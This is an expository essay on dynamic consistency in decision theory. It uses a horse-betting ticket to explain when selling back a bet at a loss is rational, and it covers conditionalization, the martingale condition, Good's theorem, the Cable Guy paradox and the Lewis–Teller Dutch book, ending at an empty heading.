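# Selling Back an Accepted Bet: Dynamic Consistency and When Learning Justifies a Change of Plan

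## Bets, plans and the meaning of dynamic consistency

An agent (a person, a firm or anything else that chooses based on its beliefs and desires) is dynamically consistent when the plan it judged best at the start is still the one it judges best at every later choice the plan leads to. Economists and philosophers use this idea to distinguish mistaken changes of plan from sensible ones. Bets are a convenient test case because the price an agent will accept for a bet gives a numerical measure of its beliefs.

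Suppose an agent buys a bet and later sells it back for less than it paid, so that it loses money through two choices of its own. Sometimes one of those choices was wrong, but an agent can also have good reasons for both, and nobody can tell which is the case from the two prices alone.

### A ticket on a horse

On Monday a bookmaker offers an agent a ticket for $45. It pays $100 if a certain horse wins on Saturday and nothing otherwise. On Wednesday a veterinary laboratory will report a good or bad test result for the horse. On Thursday a dealer will offer $30 for the ticket, whatever the report. The agent knows on Monday that this offer is coming, and the dealer knows nothing about the horse that the agent does not, so the offer gives the agent no new information about the horse.

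Suppose that on Monday the agent sees 100 equally likely ways for the week to go. In 42 of them the report is good and the horse wins, in 18 the report is good and the horse loses, in 8 the report is bad and the horse wins, and in 32 the report is bad and the horse loses. All the probabilities in this example can be calculated from these four numbers.

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. The horse wins in 50 of the 100 cases, so the agent's credence in a win is 0.50. The *fair price* of a bet is the price at which the agent is indifferent between buying and not buying it. For an agent who values money linearly, this is the expected payoff, here 0.50 × $100 = $50. At $45, the ticket costs $5 less than its fair price. In the general form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a ticket with stake S costs qS, where q is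 the "betting quotient" that the argument ties to the buyer's credence.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing on the supposition of another, calculated by dividing the probability of both by the probability of the thing supposed. The probability of a win is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70 supposing a good report, and 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20 supposing a bad one. The agent already has both conditional probabilities on Monday. *Conditionalization* is the rule that an agent who learns E, and nothing more, should adopt as its new credences its old credences conditional on E. An agent who follows this rule on Wednesday will value the ticket at $70 after a good report and $20 after a bad one. The two possible reports form a *partition*, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The average of the two later prices, weighted by the probabilities of the reports, equals Monday's price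 of $50. This is an instance of what probability theorists call the martingale condition.

### One plan, several courses of behaviour

A decision tree shows the week's choices and chance events in order. At the root, the agent chooses whether to buy the ticket. Declining ends the tree at $0. Buying leads to a chance point, the report, which is good with probability 0.60 and bad with probability 0.40. After either report, the agent chooses whether to keep the ticket or sell it for $30. Selling ends the tree with a net loss of $15. Keeping the ticket leads to the race, which ends in a gain of $55 or a loss of $45. The two branches differ only in the chance of a win, which is 0.70 after a good report and 0.20 after a bad one.

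A *contingent plan* is a rule, fixed in advance, for what to do after each thing the agent might learn. An agent that buys can choose among four such plans.

| After a good report | After a bad report | Expected receipts | Less the $45 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | sell | 0.6 × $70 + 0.4 × $30 = $54 | +$9 |
| keep | keep | 0.6 × $70 + 0.4 × $20 = $50 | +$5 |
| sell | sell | 0.6 × $30 + 0.4 × $30 = $30 | −$15 |
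| sell | keep | 0.6 × $30 + 0.4 × $20 = $26 | −$19 |

The best plan is to buy the ticket, keep it after a good report and sell it after a bad one. Suppose the report is bad, so the agent, having bought at $45 on Monday, sells at $30 on Thursday. The agent is still following its original plan, although its credence in a win has fallen from 0.50 to 0.20 and a bystander who knew nothing of the laboratory would say it had changed its mind. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, describe a strategy as a set of instructions that one could hand to somebody else to carry out. The agent could have given a broker such instructions on Monday: buy, hold if the report is good, and sell for $30 if it is bad. The broker would have made the same trades without needing any opinion about the horses.

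The trades are equally compatible with a much worse policy. An agent following the third line of the table, who sells whether the report is good or bad, would also have bought at $45 and sold at $30 in a week with a bad report. The two agents differ in what they would have done after a good report, which can't be observed in that week.

Sarin and Wakker call an agent dynamically consistent if the choices it makes step by step through a decision tree match those it would make if it had to commit to a complete strategy at the start, before any uncertainty was resolved. In their example, a firm makes a production decision, observes whether the unit cost is high or low, and then decides how to market the product. The firm is dynamically consistent if its marketing decision at each cost level is the one it would have committed to at the start.

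An agent that maximises expected value and conditionalizes will pass, as the table shows. On Monday, when the agent plans for a bad report, it compares 0.4 × $30 for selling with 0.4 × $20 for keeping. On Thursday, after a bad report, it compares $30 with $20. The ranking is the same because the factor of 0.4 multiplied both sides. The $45 doesn't affect the ranking either, since it is spent whether the agent sells or keeps the ticket. An agent that refuses to sell because $30 is less than it paid is making the wrong comparison. It should compare the $30 with the $20 that the ticket is now worth to it.

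The decision tree used to test for dynamic consistency has to be the agent's own. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, considers an investor in a start-up whose only drug is in trials. An analyst might assume that the company will announce either that the drug performed badly or that it did not, and might test the investor's choices against plans for those two announcements. But the investor may instead expect a report on whether the drug did well, full results, or no announcement at all. Her plans then cover different contingencies, so a mismatch with the analyst's list does not show that she is dynamically inconsistent. Likewise, if the agent with the ticket thinks that the laboratory may miss its deadline, the agent's plan needs a third clause for that case, and a choice made on Thursday after no report should be compared only with that clause.

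### Strotz's problem: a plan overturned with nothing learned

The modern discussion in economics goes back to a problem that involves no learning. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over time, and asked of the plan that looks best today: "will he abide by it or disobey it"? Strotz set risk and uncertainty aside and assumed that everything the person expected about future desires and means comes true, but still concluded that in general the person will disobey the plan.

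The trouble comes from how the person discounts the future. In Strotz's model, the satisfaction from consuming at date t gets a weight λ(t − τ), where τ is the present date, so it depends on how far away t is. Strotz contrasts this with a weight that depends on the calendar date. He might value champagne next September 26 because it is his birthday, and that reason will be just as strong in August as it is now. If he values it less only because it is months away, the weight will change as the day approaches.

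Suppose, for illustration, that the person gives satisfaction a weight of 1 this year, 0.6 next year and 0.5 the year after, and that satisfaction is the logarithm of spending, so the best division of a sum is in proportion to the weights. In 1956 the person sets aside $1,100 for the following two years and plans to spend $600 in 1957 and $500 in 1958. When 1957 arrives, its weight is 1 and the weight for 1958 is 0.6, so the best division is now $687.50 and $412.50. The person has received no news and still uses the same weighting function, but the old plan is no longer best because the weights move forward with the calendar.

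Strotz proved that only one family of discount functions avoids this inconsistency, λ(t) = k^t, where each extra year of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion. He called it the "harmony case". For example, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, 1957 counts for 1.25 times as much as 1958 whether the person is deciding in 1956 or in 1957.

Psychologists have since found much evidence that people and other animals do not discount in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the typical pattern as two crossing curves. The larger, later reward is valued more when both rewards are far off, but the smaller one is valued more once it is near. The entry's example is someone who always intends to save for retirement but, each time the moment comes, prefers one more small indulgence first.

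Strotz did not think such a person patently irrational, provided he takes the coming conflict into account. The person can bind himself in advance, which Strotz called precommitment. Strotz did this by having his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though it meant giving up interest. Alternatively, the person can choose the best plan among those he will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning and later writers call sophisticated choice. They distinguish it from naive choice, which ignores one's later choices, and resolute choice, which means carrying out the original plan because one adopted it.

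The chance to sell on Thursday raises the ticket's value from $50 to $54, so on Monday the agent would pay up to $4 for that chance. Strotz's planner, by contrast, would pay to be rid of his chance to reconsider. Strotz thought that people bind themselves less often than his theory suggests because, under uncertainty, they also want to keep their options open.

### Three things "inconsistent" can mean

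In everyday speech, an agent is inconsistent if it does one thing at one time and the opposite at another. This report calls that *reversal*. Buying the ticket on Monday and selling it on Thursday is a reversal, and so is lowering a credence from 0.50 to 0.20. Reversal is not a fault in itself, because learning involves changing one's credences.

Dynamic inconsistency in the strict sense is *departure*: the agent abandons a plan that, judged from the start, was still the best one. Strotz's spender does this, and so does an agent that keeps the ticket after a bad report because it cannot bear to sell at a loss. That agent is inconsistent even though it never reverses its purchase, because it has dropped a plan worth $54 for one worth $50.

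Departure is hard to detect from outside, even with a lot of data. In a snack experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only a fifth did so when they got a surprise chance to choose again on the day. Researchers have often cited the result as a textbook preference reversal. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, reproduced those percentages with a population of perfectly consistent agents. Each has a 20 percent chance of feeling gorged on the day, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5 units of utility; otherwise the unhealthy one is better by 1. An agent who does not yet know how it will feel should order the healthy snack, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 is negative. If 38 percent of the agents do not know and the other 62 percent do, then about half order healthy snacks, a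 fifth eat them, and every switch goes towards the unhealthy one. (The working paper has all 38 percent switching. It should be about 30, because a fifth of the uninformed do turn out to be gorged.)

Their general result covers cases where the options lie along a line and the agent likes them less the further they are from its favourite, which is true of any choice between two options. If the analyst observes the agent's whole initial ranking, the choices rule out a consistent expected-utility maximiser only if there is some pair of options whose ranking the agent always reverses, whatever it learns in between. For the ticket, that would mean preferring it to $30 on Monday and then preferring the $30 whether the report is good or bad. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) kept the result in the published version of the paper.

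The remaining sense is exposure to *certain loss*, which means that the agent would accept each of a set of trades when offered, though together they lose money however things turn out. The agent that sells after either report pays $45, gets back $30, and is $15 down before the race starts. Philosophers call such a set of trades a Dutch book, or a diachronic Dutch book if the offers come at different times. Offers made at the same time can also guarantee a loss. An agent with a credence of 0.50 that the horse will win and 0.60 that it will not would pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if it wins and $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it does not. If the agent bought both on Monday morning, it would be sure to lose $10 without having reversed a choice or departed from a plan.

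On the reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds most defensible, the defect in such an agent lies in its evaluations, because it judges each trade fair when the trades together cannot be. The agent need not lose any money. It may never meet anyone who offers the trades, it can refuse to bet, and, as the entry points out, it could even profit from the same evaluations if the trades ran the other way. One can find the defect from the agent's credences and values without knowing anything about horses. A dealer who had seen the laboratory's report early could also take money from the agent, but that would show only that the dealer knew more.

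### Assumptions

All of this arithmetic leans on three simplifications, which hold from here on until the argument drops them one at a time.

The agent values money linearly, so a second $50 is worth as much to it as the first. Otherwise, a credence of 0.50 would not guarantee that $50 is the fair price for a bet that pays $100, and the agent might accept a low selling price because it fears losing rather than because it doubts the horse will win.

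The agent also has no other use for the cash. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets on its own, but not both. Timing also matters, because a seller gets money now and makes any payout later, while a buyer has to wait, so the same ticket can be worth different amounts to each. An agent that badly needs $30 on Thursday may sell after a *good* report, with its credence at 0.70, and we could infer nothing about its beliefs from the sale.

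Finally, the bets do not affect the events they are about. Holding a ticket on a horse, for example, does not make it run faster. A jockey betting on his own race would be in a different position, because his credence in a win depends partly on what he is about to do.

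## When learning justifies selling a bet back

The following week the laboratory tests a second horse. A ticket again costs $45 and pays $100 if the horse wins, and on Monday the agent's credence in a win is again 0.5. This time the agent thinks a good report and a bad report are equally likely, and its credence will rise to 0.8 after a good one or fall to 0.2 after a bad one. The agent buys the ticket. Wednesday's report is bad, and on Thursday the agent sells the ticket to the dealer for $30, losing $15 overall without having made a mistake.

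On Monday the agent paid $45 for a bet it valued at $50, and on Thursday it sold the bet for $30 when it valued it at $20. The agent still thinks the horse has a one in five chance of winning, and if the horse does win, the agent would have made $55 by keeping the bet. That wouldn't make the sale wrong, because on Thursday the agent had only the report to go on.

Fuchs and Schack (2018), in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, describe an investor in the same position. He buys 500 shares at $20, changes his view of the market overnight and sells them at $18. He has lost $1,000, but he was only cutting his losses. They add that if he already knows when he buys that he will consider $18 the fair price the next day, he is foolish to pay more than $18. His trades are the same in both versions, so the mistake in the second must be in what he expected when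 he bought.

### Why the later prices average out to today's

A win must come with a good report or with a bad one, and it can't come with both. The agent's credence in a win is therefore the sum of two parts:

P(win) = P(good and win) + P(bad and win)

By the definition of conditional probability, each part is a product. Writing the products out gives the law of total probability:

P(win) = P(good) × P(win | good) + P(bad) × P(win | bad) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

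These numbers are all Monday's credences, and alone they don't imply anything about Wednesday's. If the agent conditionalizes, it will adopt P(win | good) after a good report and P(win | bad) after a bad one. Its credence on Wednesday will then be either 0.8 or 0.2, and its credence on Monday is the weighted average of the two, which is the martingale condition. Multiplying by $100 gives the same condition for prices: $50 = 0.5 × $80 + 0.5 × $20. With more possible reports, the sum has more terms but the derivation is the same.

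The agent knows that the ticket's value will rise or fall by $30 this week. This is consistent with the martingale condition, which only requires that the expected change be zero. If the agent expected the ticket to be worth $40 on average after the report, it would have no reason to value it at $50 now.

People often learn without a list of possible reports, for instance by watching the horse in the paddock or thinking the race over again. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, derives the average without one. He requires only that the agent regard the coming change as genuine learning. This means that the agent's present credence in a win, supposing that its later credence will be 0.8, is also 0.8, and likewise for any other number. Philosophers call this requirement Reflection, and Fuchs and Schack derive the same average from it.

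An agent whose prices do not average out in this way is open to exploitation. Catonini and Lanzani, in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, consider a bookmaker who offers one bet after each discovery. They prove that the bookmaker can arrange bets on which the agent never gains and sometimes loses if, and only if, some belief of the agent's is not a weighted average of the beliefs that might come next. (The best-known bets of this kind, which David Lewis devised and Paul Teller first reported, are aimed at agents who plan to depart from conditionalization.)

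The weights in the average are the agent's own probabilities, which can be wrong. Suppose the laboratory gives bad reports on nine horses out of ten. An agent that thinks good and bad reports are equally likely will usually sell at a loss, even though its prices average out exactly under its own probabilities.

### A resale at a loss cannot be the right response to everything

If an agent would be willing to resell a ticket at a loss whatever it learned after buying it, then it paid more than the ticket was worth to it. This result separates the two investors. To prove it, let V be what the ticket is worth to the agent on Monday, b the price the agent pays, and s a resale price lower than b. Suppose that the ticket will be worth less than s to the agent after every possible report. V is an average of these possible later values, so it is also below s, and therefore below b.

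If the ticket was worth at least its price on Monday, at least one possible report must leave it worth V or more, so it cannot be worth less than a lower resale price after every report. If a bad report would lower the ticket's value from $50 to $20, an equally likely good report must raise it to $80. Strack and Taubinsky's test, which looked for a ranking that reverses no matter what the agent learns, uses the same arithmetic.

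The agent may still think it *likely* that it will sell at a loss. Let q be the agent's probability that the ticket, worth $50 on Monday, will be worth $30 or less on Thursday. Even if the ticket were worth the full $100 in every other case, its average value would be at most $30q + $100(1 − q). Since that average must be at least $50, q can be at most 50/70, or about 0.71.

With a larger prize, the limit is higher. For a ticket that is also worth $50 but pays $10,000, q can be as high as 0.998, but no higher. Someone who buys long shots can therefore regret almost every purchase by Thursday and still have been right to make them all.

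The discussion so far concerns what the ticket is worth to the agent, but the agent may not act on that value. Suppose its prices average out correctly, so its beliefs satisfy the martingale condition. If it values the ticket at $80 after a good report and sells it for $30, it still loses $50 by its own valuation.

### What the right to resell is worth

So far the resale has only limited the damage. It can also be the reason for buying. Suppose the bookmaker raises the price of the ticket to $52, which is more than the $50 it is worth to an agent that has to keep it until Saturday. If the agent can count on the dealer's offer of $30, it will keep the ticket after a good report and sell it after a bad one, and the ticket together with the right to resell is worth

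0.5 × $80 + 0.5 × $30 = $55

The agent should therefore pay the $52. It knows on Monday that there is a 50% chance it will sell on Thursday at a loss of $22. The purchase makes sense at $52 only because the agent is prepared to sell, so selling at a loss doesn't show that it paid too much.

The right to resell, which a trader would call a put option, adds $5 because it gives the agent $30 instead of $20 half the time. Its value depends on how much the agent expects to learn. If the laboratory's test were uninformative, the agent would still value the ticket at $50 on Thursday, would never sell it for $30, and should pay nothing for the right. If the test were perfect, so that a bad report meant certain defeat, the ticket with the right to resell would be worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $30 = $65.

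If the agent is instead *obliged* to sell the ticket for $30 on Thursday, regardless of what it learns from the report, the ticket is worth $30 to it.

### Good's theorem on free information

The $5 illustrates a general theorem. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why, on one account of probability, anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence to probabilities based on less. The statistician I. J. Good answered him in a three-page note in 1967. He proved that an agent never does worse in expectation by looking at free information before choosing, and does strictly better if there is any chance that the information will change its choice. L. J. Savage had already proved a form of the result in 1954, and Skyrms found a version in two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

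The ticket alone can illustrate the proof. Suppose the agent already owns it and must choose whether to keep it or sell it for $30.

| | Good report | Bad report | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | $80 | $20 | $50 |
| Sell | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Whichever is better after each report | $80 | $30 | $55 |

An agent that chooses without seeing the report has to pick one of the first two rows, and the better of them averages $50. An agent that waits for the report gets the third row. In each column, the third row's entry is at least as large as the entries above it, so its average is at least $50.

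In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes. A government that wants to maximise total income and can choose a separate tax regime for each state will do at least as well as one that has to impose a single regime on the whole country.

Skyrms also connects the theorem to the martingale condition. With the right to sell at $30, the ticket is worth $30 at any credence up to 0.3, and above that its value rises in a straight line to $100. Because the graph of its value bends upwards, the average of the ticket's values at two credences is at least its value at the average credence. The martingale condition fixes the average credence at 0.5, where the ticket is worth $50. Its values at 0.8 and 0.2 are $80 and $30, which average $55.

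The theorem holds in expectation. A misleading report may lead the agent to sell a ticket that then wins, leaving the agent worse off that week than if it had never looked.

It also makes several assumptions, most of which Skyrms sets out. One is that the information is free, and Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs, as well as money. If the laboratory charged $6 for the report, the agent should refuse, since the report is worth only $5 to it.

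Observing something must not change it. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Abbott keeps asking whether a match is dry. Costello finally assures him that it is because he lit it earlier to check, but lighting the match used it up.

The agent must also be sure that it will respond well to what it learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes that a "mindworm" is about to make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act available. Either of them would sell our ticket after a good report and keep it after a bad one, for an average of 0.5 × $30 + 0.5 × $20 = $25. For them the dealer's offer halves the ticket's value, and on Monday they should be willing to pay up to $25 to keep the dealer away. An agent that can't bring itself to sell at a loss has a milder version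 of this problem, because it gains nothing from the offer.

Finally, Good's theorem assumes Savage's decision theory, in which the agent weighs outcomes by the probabilities of states that do not depend on its choice. Skyrms points out that the theorem fails if the agent treats its own act as evidence about the state, which matters for bets on what the agent will do. The possible reports must also form a partition, and Ahmed and Salow give a counterexample in which the propositions the agent might learn overlap.

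Some of the theorem's premises can be relaxed. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to evidence that the agent never becomes certain of, such as a smudged report that is probably bad. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, puts Good's "proved" in quotation marks and calls the conclusion clearly false. The two views are compatible, because nobody disputes that the conclusion follows from the premises. The premises are all reasonable for a ticket on a horse and a laboratory report.

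### What an observer can infer

An observer who sees one purchase at $45 and one sale at $30 can infer very little. In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2024) proves a strong form of this for a forecaster who announces probabilities for all future observations, revises them after each one, and never gives a possible outcome a probability of zero. Whatever forecasts and outcomes an observer records, some background information would have made every forecast the correct conditional probability. A weather service that moves from 90 percent rain to 10 percent overnight may look erratic to someone who knows only that yesterday was dry, because the service also has data from stations around the world and from space.

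The observer can do better with many resales, and Vovk proposes a test based on betting. A sceptic starts with a little capital and trades with the forecaster at the forecaster's prices, buying and reselling as the prices change. He has to stop if his capital falls below zero. If he becomes many times richer, that is evidence against the forecasts.

For example, suppose that each week the agent values a new ticket at $50 on Monday. The sceptic starts with $50, sells the agent one ticket at that price, and buys it back on Thursday at whatever the agent then thinks it is worth. The most he can lose is $50, if the value rises to $100. If it falls to $30 instead, he makes $20, which increases his capital by 40 percent, and the next week he trades in proportion to his new capital. After nine such weeks he has about $1,033, more than 20 times what he started with. If the agent's prices satisfy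 the martingale condition, it must have given each fall a probability of at most 5/7, and the whole run a probability of at most about 0.048.

Such a run gives the observer reason to suspect the agent, but it does not show what is wrong. The agent's prices may fail to average out, or they may average out with badly mistaken weights, as they did for the agent that misjudged how often the laboratory gives bad reports. The agent may also have been unlucky. Vovk's test is for *agreement with reality*, which he distinguishes from *coherence*, or how the forecasts fit together.

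The observer also has to count the tickets that the agent kept, because the relevant figure is how often a purchase leads to a resale. Among 100 purchases like the one at the start of this section, about 50 will end in a resale, each at a loss of $15. A list of only those sales would make the agent look hopeless, although it is following the best plan available.

The full plan is much better evidence than any record of trades, because it covers the reports that never came. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows how much it can settle. He considers an agent that values money linearly and gives every possible course of events some probability. He proves that three descriptions of such an agent are equivalent:

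- somewhere in its plan, it fails to conditionalize;
- there is a bet that it would accept at one point and reject at another;
- someone can offer it a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

The second description covers bets that have no effect unless events reach the later point, such as a contract to buy our ticket for $30 if, and only if, the report is bad. On Monday the agent values this contract at 0.5 × ($20 − $30) = −$5, and after a bad report at −$10, so it refuses both times. If it refused on Monday and accepted on Thursday, it would have updated incorrectly.

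Weinstein also shows that rare lapses expose an agent to only a small guaranteed loss. The loss that a bookmaker can guarantee is at most the probability the agent initially gave to updating in some other way, multiplied by the most it ever wagers along one course of events. If the agent gives such lapses a probability of 1 percent and never wagers more than $100 along one course of events, the guaranteed loss is at most $1.

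### Innocent reasons for always reselling

An agent may sensibly plan to resell after every report, most obviously to make a profit, as a shopkeeper does. If the dealer offers $85, the agent should sell after either report, because the ticket will never be worth more than $80 to it. The proof above applies only to resale at a *lower* price than the agent paid.

A need for cash can justify selling at a loss, but only if the agent was not certain of it in advance. Suppose that on Monday the agent sees a one in ten chance of a bill on Thursday that it could pay only by selling the ticket, and that the bill is unrelated to the horse. The ticket with the right to resell is then worth 0.9 × $55 + 0.1 × $30 = $52.50, so it is still a good buy at $45. If the bill comes, the agent will sell for $30 after either report. This is only part of its plan, which has four entries, one for each combination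 of report and bill. In the two entries without a bill, the agent sells only after a bad report. If the agent was sure on Monday that the bill was coming, the need for cash does not justify the loss, because the agent would have done better to keep the $45.

The same goes for a better offer elsewhere. On Thursday the agent may find a ticket on another race that costs $30 and is worth $95 to it, but have no money to buy it without selling its current ticket, which is worth $80 to it. It is then right to sell the current ticket and buy the new one. If the agent had known for certain on Monday that this chance was coming, tying up its money then would have been foolish.

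A bet can also pay something before the resale. If the investor's company pays a dividend of $2 a share overnight, he can buy at $20, sell at $18 and break even, and he can know all of this when he buys. Fuchs and Schack assume an interest rate of zero. A positive rate would make a certain fall in price even harder to justify, because a ticket that pays only on Saturday should then rise in price, on average, as Saturday approaches.

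### The Cable Guy: certain regret without a certain loss

In 2005 the philosopher Alan Hájek published a puzzle in which an agent seems certain to think less of a fair bet later on. A cable installer will come between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and every moment is equally likely. The agent can bet at even odds on the morning (up to and including noon) or the afternoon, and the two bets look equally good.

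But suppose the agent bets on the morning. However early the installer comes, there will be some time after 8 before he arrives. During that time, part of the morning has gone and all of the afternoon is left, so the agent will wish it had bet on the afternoon. Hájek considered a principle he called Avoid Certain Frustration: do not choose an option if you are certain that a rational future self will prefer the other one, unless both options have this defect. The principle favours the afternoon, even though the installer is equally likely to come in either period.

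At any fixed later time, though, the probability-weighted average of the possible credences in the afternoon equals the credence at 8, which is 0.5. By 8:06, a tenth of an hour has passed out of eight. The probability that the installer has not come by then is 7.9/8 = 0.9875, and if he has not, the credence in the afternoon rises to 4/7.9, or about 0.506. If he has already come, it is 0. The average is (7.9/8) × (4/7.9) = 0.5. A $100 ticket on the morning will very probably have lost about 63 cents in value by 8:06, but there is a 1 in 80 chance that it has won.

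A dealer can't make money on average from the agent's foreseeable regret. Suppose he offers to buy the morning ticket for $49 once its value to the agent has fallen to that amount, which happens after about nine and a half minutes if the installer hasn't come. The probability that the installer comes sooner is 1/51, in which case the ticket pays $100. The agent therefore receives an average of 50/51 × $49 + 1/51 × $100 = $50, which is what the ticket was worth at the start.

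If the dealer offers $49.90 instead, his probability of getting the ticket rises to 0.998. It reaches 1 only when he offers $50, and at that price the agent loses nothing. So the agent can be certain that the ticket will lose some value, but there is no amount, however small, that it is certain to lose.

Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff (2008), in *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox*, reach much the same diagnosis. Like Hájek, they reject the principle, and they measure regret by the difference in expected utility between the two options. If God, whom the agent trusts completely, tells it that it will rationally regret a choice by a definite amount at some unspecified time, the agent has a reason not to make that choice. If God tells it that it will have some regret at 3 p.m., but not how much, the agent has no guidance, because the regret might be arbitrarily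 small. They add that no actual person could feel the regret in Hájek's story, because it would have to begin without a first moment.

They also show that *near*-certain regret is harmless. If the installer's day starts one minute before 8, the morning is a minute longer than the afternoon and is therefore the better bet, even though the agent has a probability of 480/481 of regretting it at some point. Sesardić, in *Avoid Certain Frustration*, uses another modified version of the story to weaken the principle's appeal. *To Thine Own Self Be Untrue*, another paper on the paradox, makes explicit that the agent can predict its change of preference only because it is sure that it will update as a Bayesian. The regret is therefore a sign that the agent is updating correctly.

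The average does fail at moments that the agent can't recognise when they come. At the last instant before the installer rings the bell, for example, the morning ticket is always worth less than $50, because some or all of the morning has passed. Its average value then is only about $15. But the agent doesn't know that the bell is about to ring, so neither it nor a dealer can plan to trade at that instant. In probability theory, a *stopping time* is a moment that one can recognise from what has happened so far. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *Stopping to reflect*, examine agents that conditionalize properly but for which "later" is not a stopping time.

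### When the possibilities are infinite

The proof that a sure resale at a loss means the purchase was bad assumes a finite list of reports and a ticket that pays at most $100 by Saturday. If the price has no ceiling and trading has no deadline, the result can fail. Suppose a share starts at $50 and goes up or down by $1 each day with equal probability. Its expected price on any given day is still $50, but with probability 1 it will eventually trade at $49. An investor who plans to sell at that price is certain to lose $1, even though each day's movement is fair. The sale may take arbitrarily long, and the price may rise to any height first.

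A stranger failure comes from probability theory itself. Probabilities are normally *countably additive*, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive possibilities occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some theorists, including Bruno de Finetti, required this only for finite lists, a weaker rule called *finite additivity*. Vovk notes that de Finetti's coherence requirement supports only the weaker rule.

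The weaker rule allows a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability zero even though one of them must be drawn. Suppose a referee tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he picks a number with this lottery. If it lands tails, he picks 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. A ticket pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Before hearing the number, the agent values the ticket at $50.

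Now the referee announces the number, say 7. The lottery gave 7 a probability of zero and the other method gave it 1/128, so the agent's credence in the lottery drops to zero. The same would have happened with any other number. An agent that conditionalizes perfectly will therefore buy the ticket for $45 and then be willing to sell it for $30, or for $1, *whatever* it learns. The derivation of the martingale condition fails at its first line because the probability that the referee used the lottery is 0.5, but the probabilities that he used it and picked each particular number are all zero and add up to zero.

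Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld analysed cases like this in 1996 under the name "reasoning to a foregone conclusion", and Goldstein returned to the paradox in *Avoiding foregone conclusions* (2001). The averaging property fails in these cases, and so does Good's theorem. If the agent owns the ticket and knows a dealer will offer $1 for it after the announcement, it should pay up to $49 not to hear the number.

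One can either take this as a reason to require countable additivity or accept that an agent whose credences are only finitely additive may sometimes plan to sell at a loss whatever happens. The choice doesn't affect the ticket on the horse, because finite and countable additivity are equivalent when there are finitely many possibilities.

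## Foreseen changes of belief and certain loss

An agent sometimes knows in advance that its beliefs will change in a way its evidence does not support. In the example of the second horse, the agent thinks on Monday that a good report and a bad one are equally likely, and its credence in a win given a good report is 0.8. But it has decided to be cautious and will move only to 0.6 if the report is good. It has no extra evidence for this caution, since any such evidence would already have lowered the 0.8.

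Lewis devised bets on which this agent loses money whatever happens during the week. Teller published them in 1973, and Lewis himself published them only in 1999.

### The Lewis–Teller bets

A is the proposition that the horse wins, and E is the proposition that the report is good. The tickets in this example pay $1 or less. On Monday the bookmaker sells the agent three of them, each at the agent's fair price.

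| Ticket | Pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1 if A and E | 0.5 × 0.8 × $1 = $0.40 |
| Second | $0.80 if not E | 0.5 × $0.80 = $0.40 |
| Third | $0.20 if E | 0.5 × $0.20 = $0.10 |

The agent has paid $0.90. If the report is bad, the second ticket pays $0.80 and the other two are worthless, so the agent has lost $0.10. If the report is good, the third ticket pays $0.20. The first ticket is now a bet on the horse, and because the agent's credence in a win is 0.6, it will sell the ticket back for $0.60. Before the race has started, it has again received $0.80 and lost $0.10.

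The first two tickets together cost $0.80 and amount to a $1 ticket on the horse, with a full refund if the report is bad. After a good report, the agent resells this bet for $0.60, a loss of $0.20. But this loss occurs after only one of the two reports, so by itself it proves nothing.

The third ticket makes the loss certain. It works like an insurance policy with a premium of $0.10, paying $0.20 after a good report, when the agent is about to lose $0.20 on the resale. The payout cancels that loss, leaving the agent down $0.10. After a bad report there is no resale and no payout, so the agent is again down $0.10.

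The general formula follows from this. Let x be the agent's credence in A conditional on E, and r the credence it plans to adopt on learning E. The insurance has to cover a loss of x − r, which arises with probability P(E), so for a $1 ticket the agent loses

P(E) × (x − r)

whatever happens. If the agent plans to move too far instead of not far enough, so that r is above x, the bookmaker buys the first two tickets from the agent on Monday and, after a good report, sells the first one back to it at its new, higher price. The agent still buys the third ticket as insurance, which now pays r − x after a good report. An agent planning to jump to 0.9 would lose 0.5 × 0.1 × $1 = $0.05. At fair prices the agent is merely indifferent to each trade, but the bookmaker can shave a cent off all four to make them attractive and still take six cents from the agent that plans to move to 0.6.

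These bets guarantee a loss for some agents that pass the averaging test in the last section. Suppose the agent plans to move to 0.6 after a good report and to 0.4 after a bad one. Its later credences in a win average 0.5, so its ticket prices satisfy the martingale condition. Catonini and Lanzani, whose bookmaker may bet only on the underlying state (here, whether the horse wins), find that such an agent cannot be made to lose for certain. The Lewis–Teller bookmaker also bets on the report, and he wins the same $0.10 as before. The agent fails the averaging test for the proposition "A and E". Its credence in that proposition is 0.4 on Monday, but will be 0.6 after a good report and 0 after a bad one, which average 0.3. So the martingale condition has to hold for combinations of the outcome and the report as well as for the outcome alone.

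### The converse theorem

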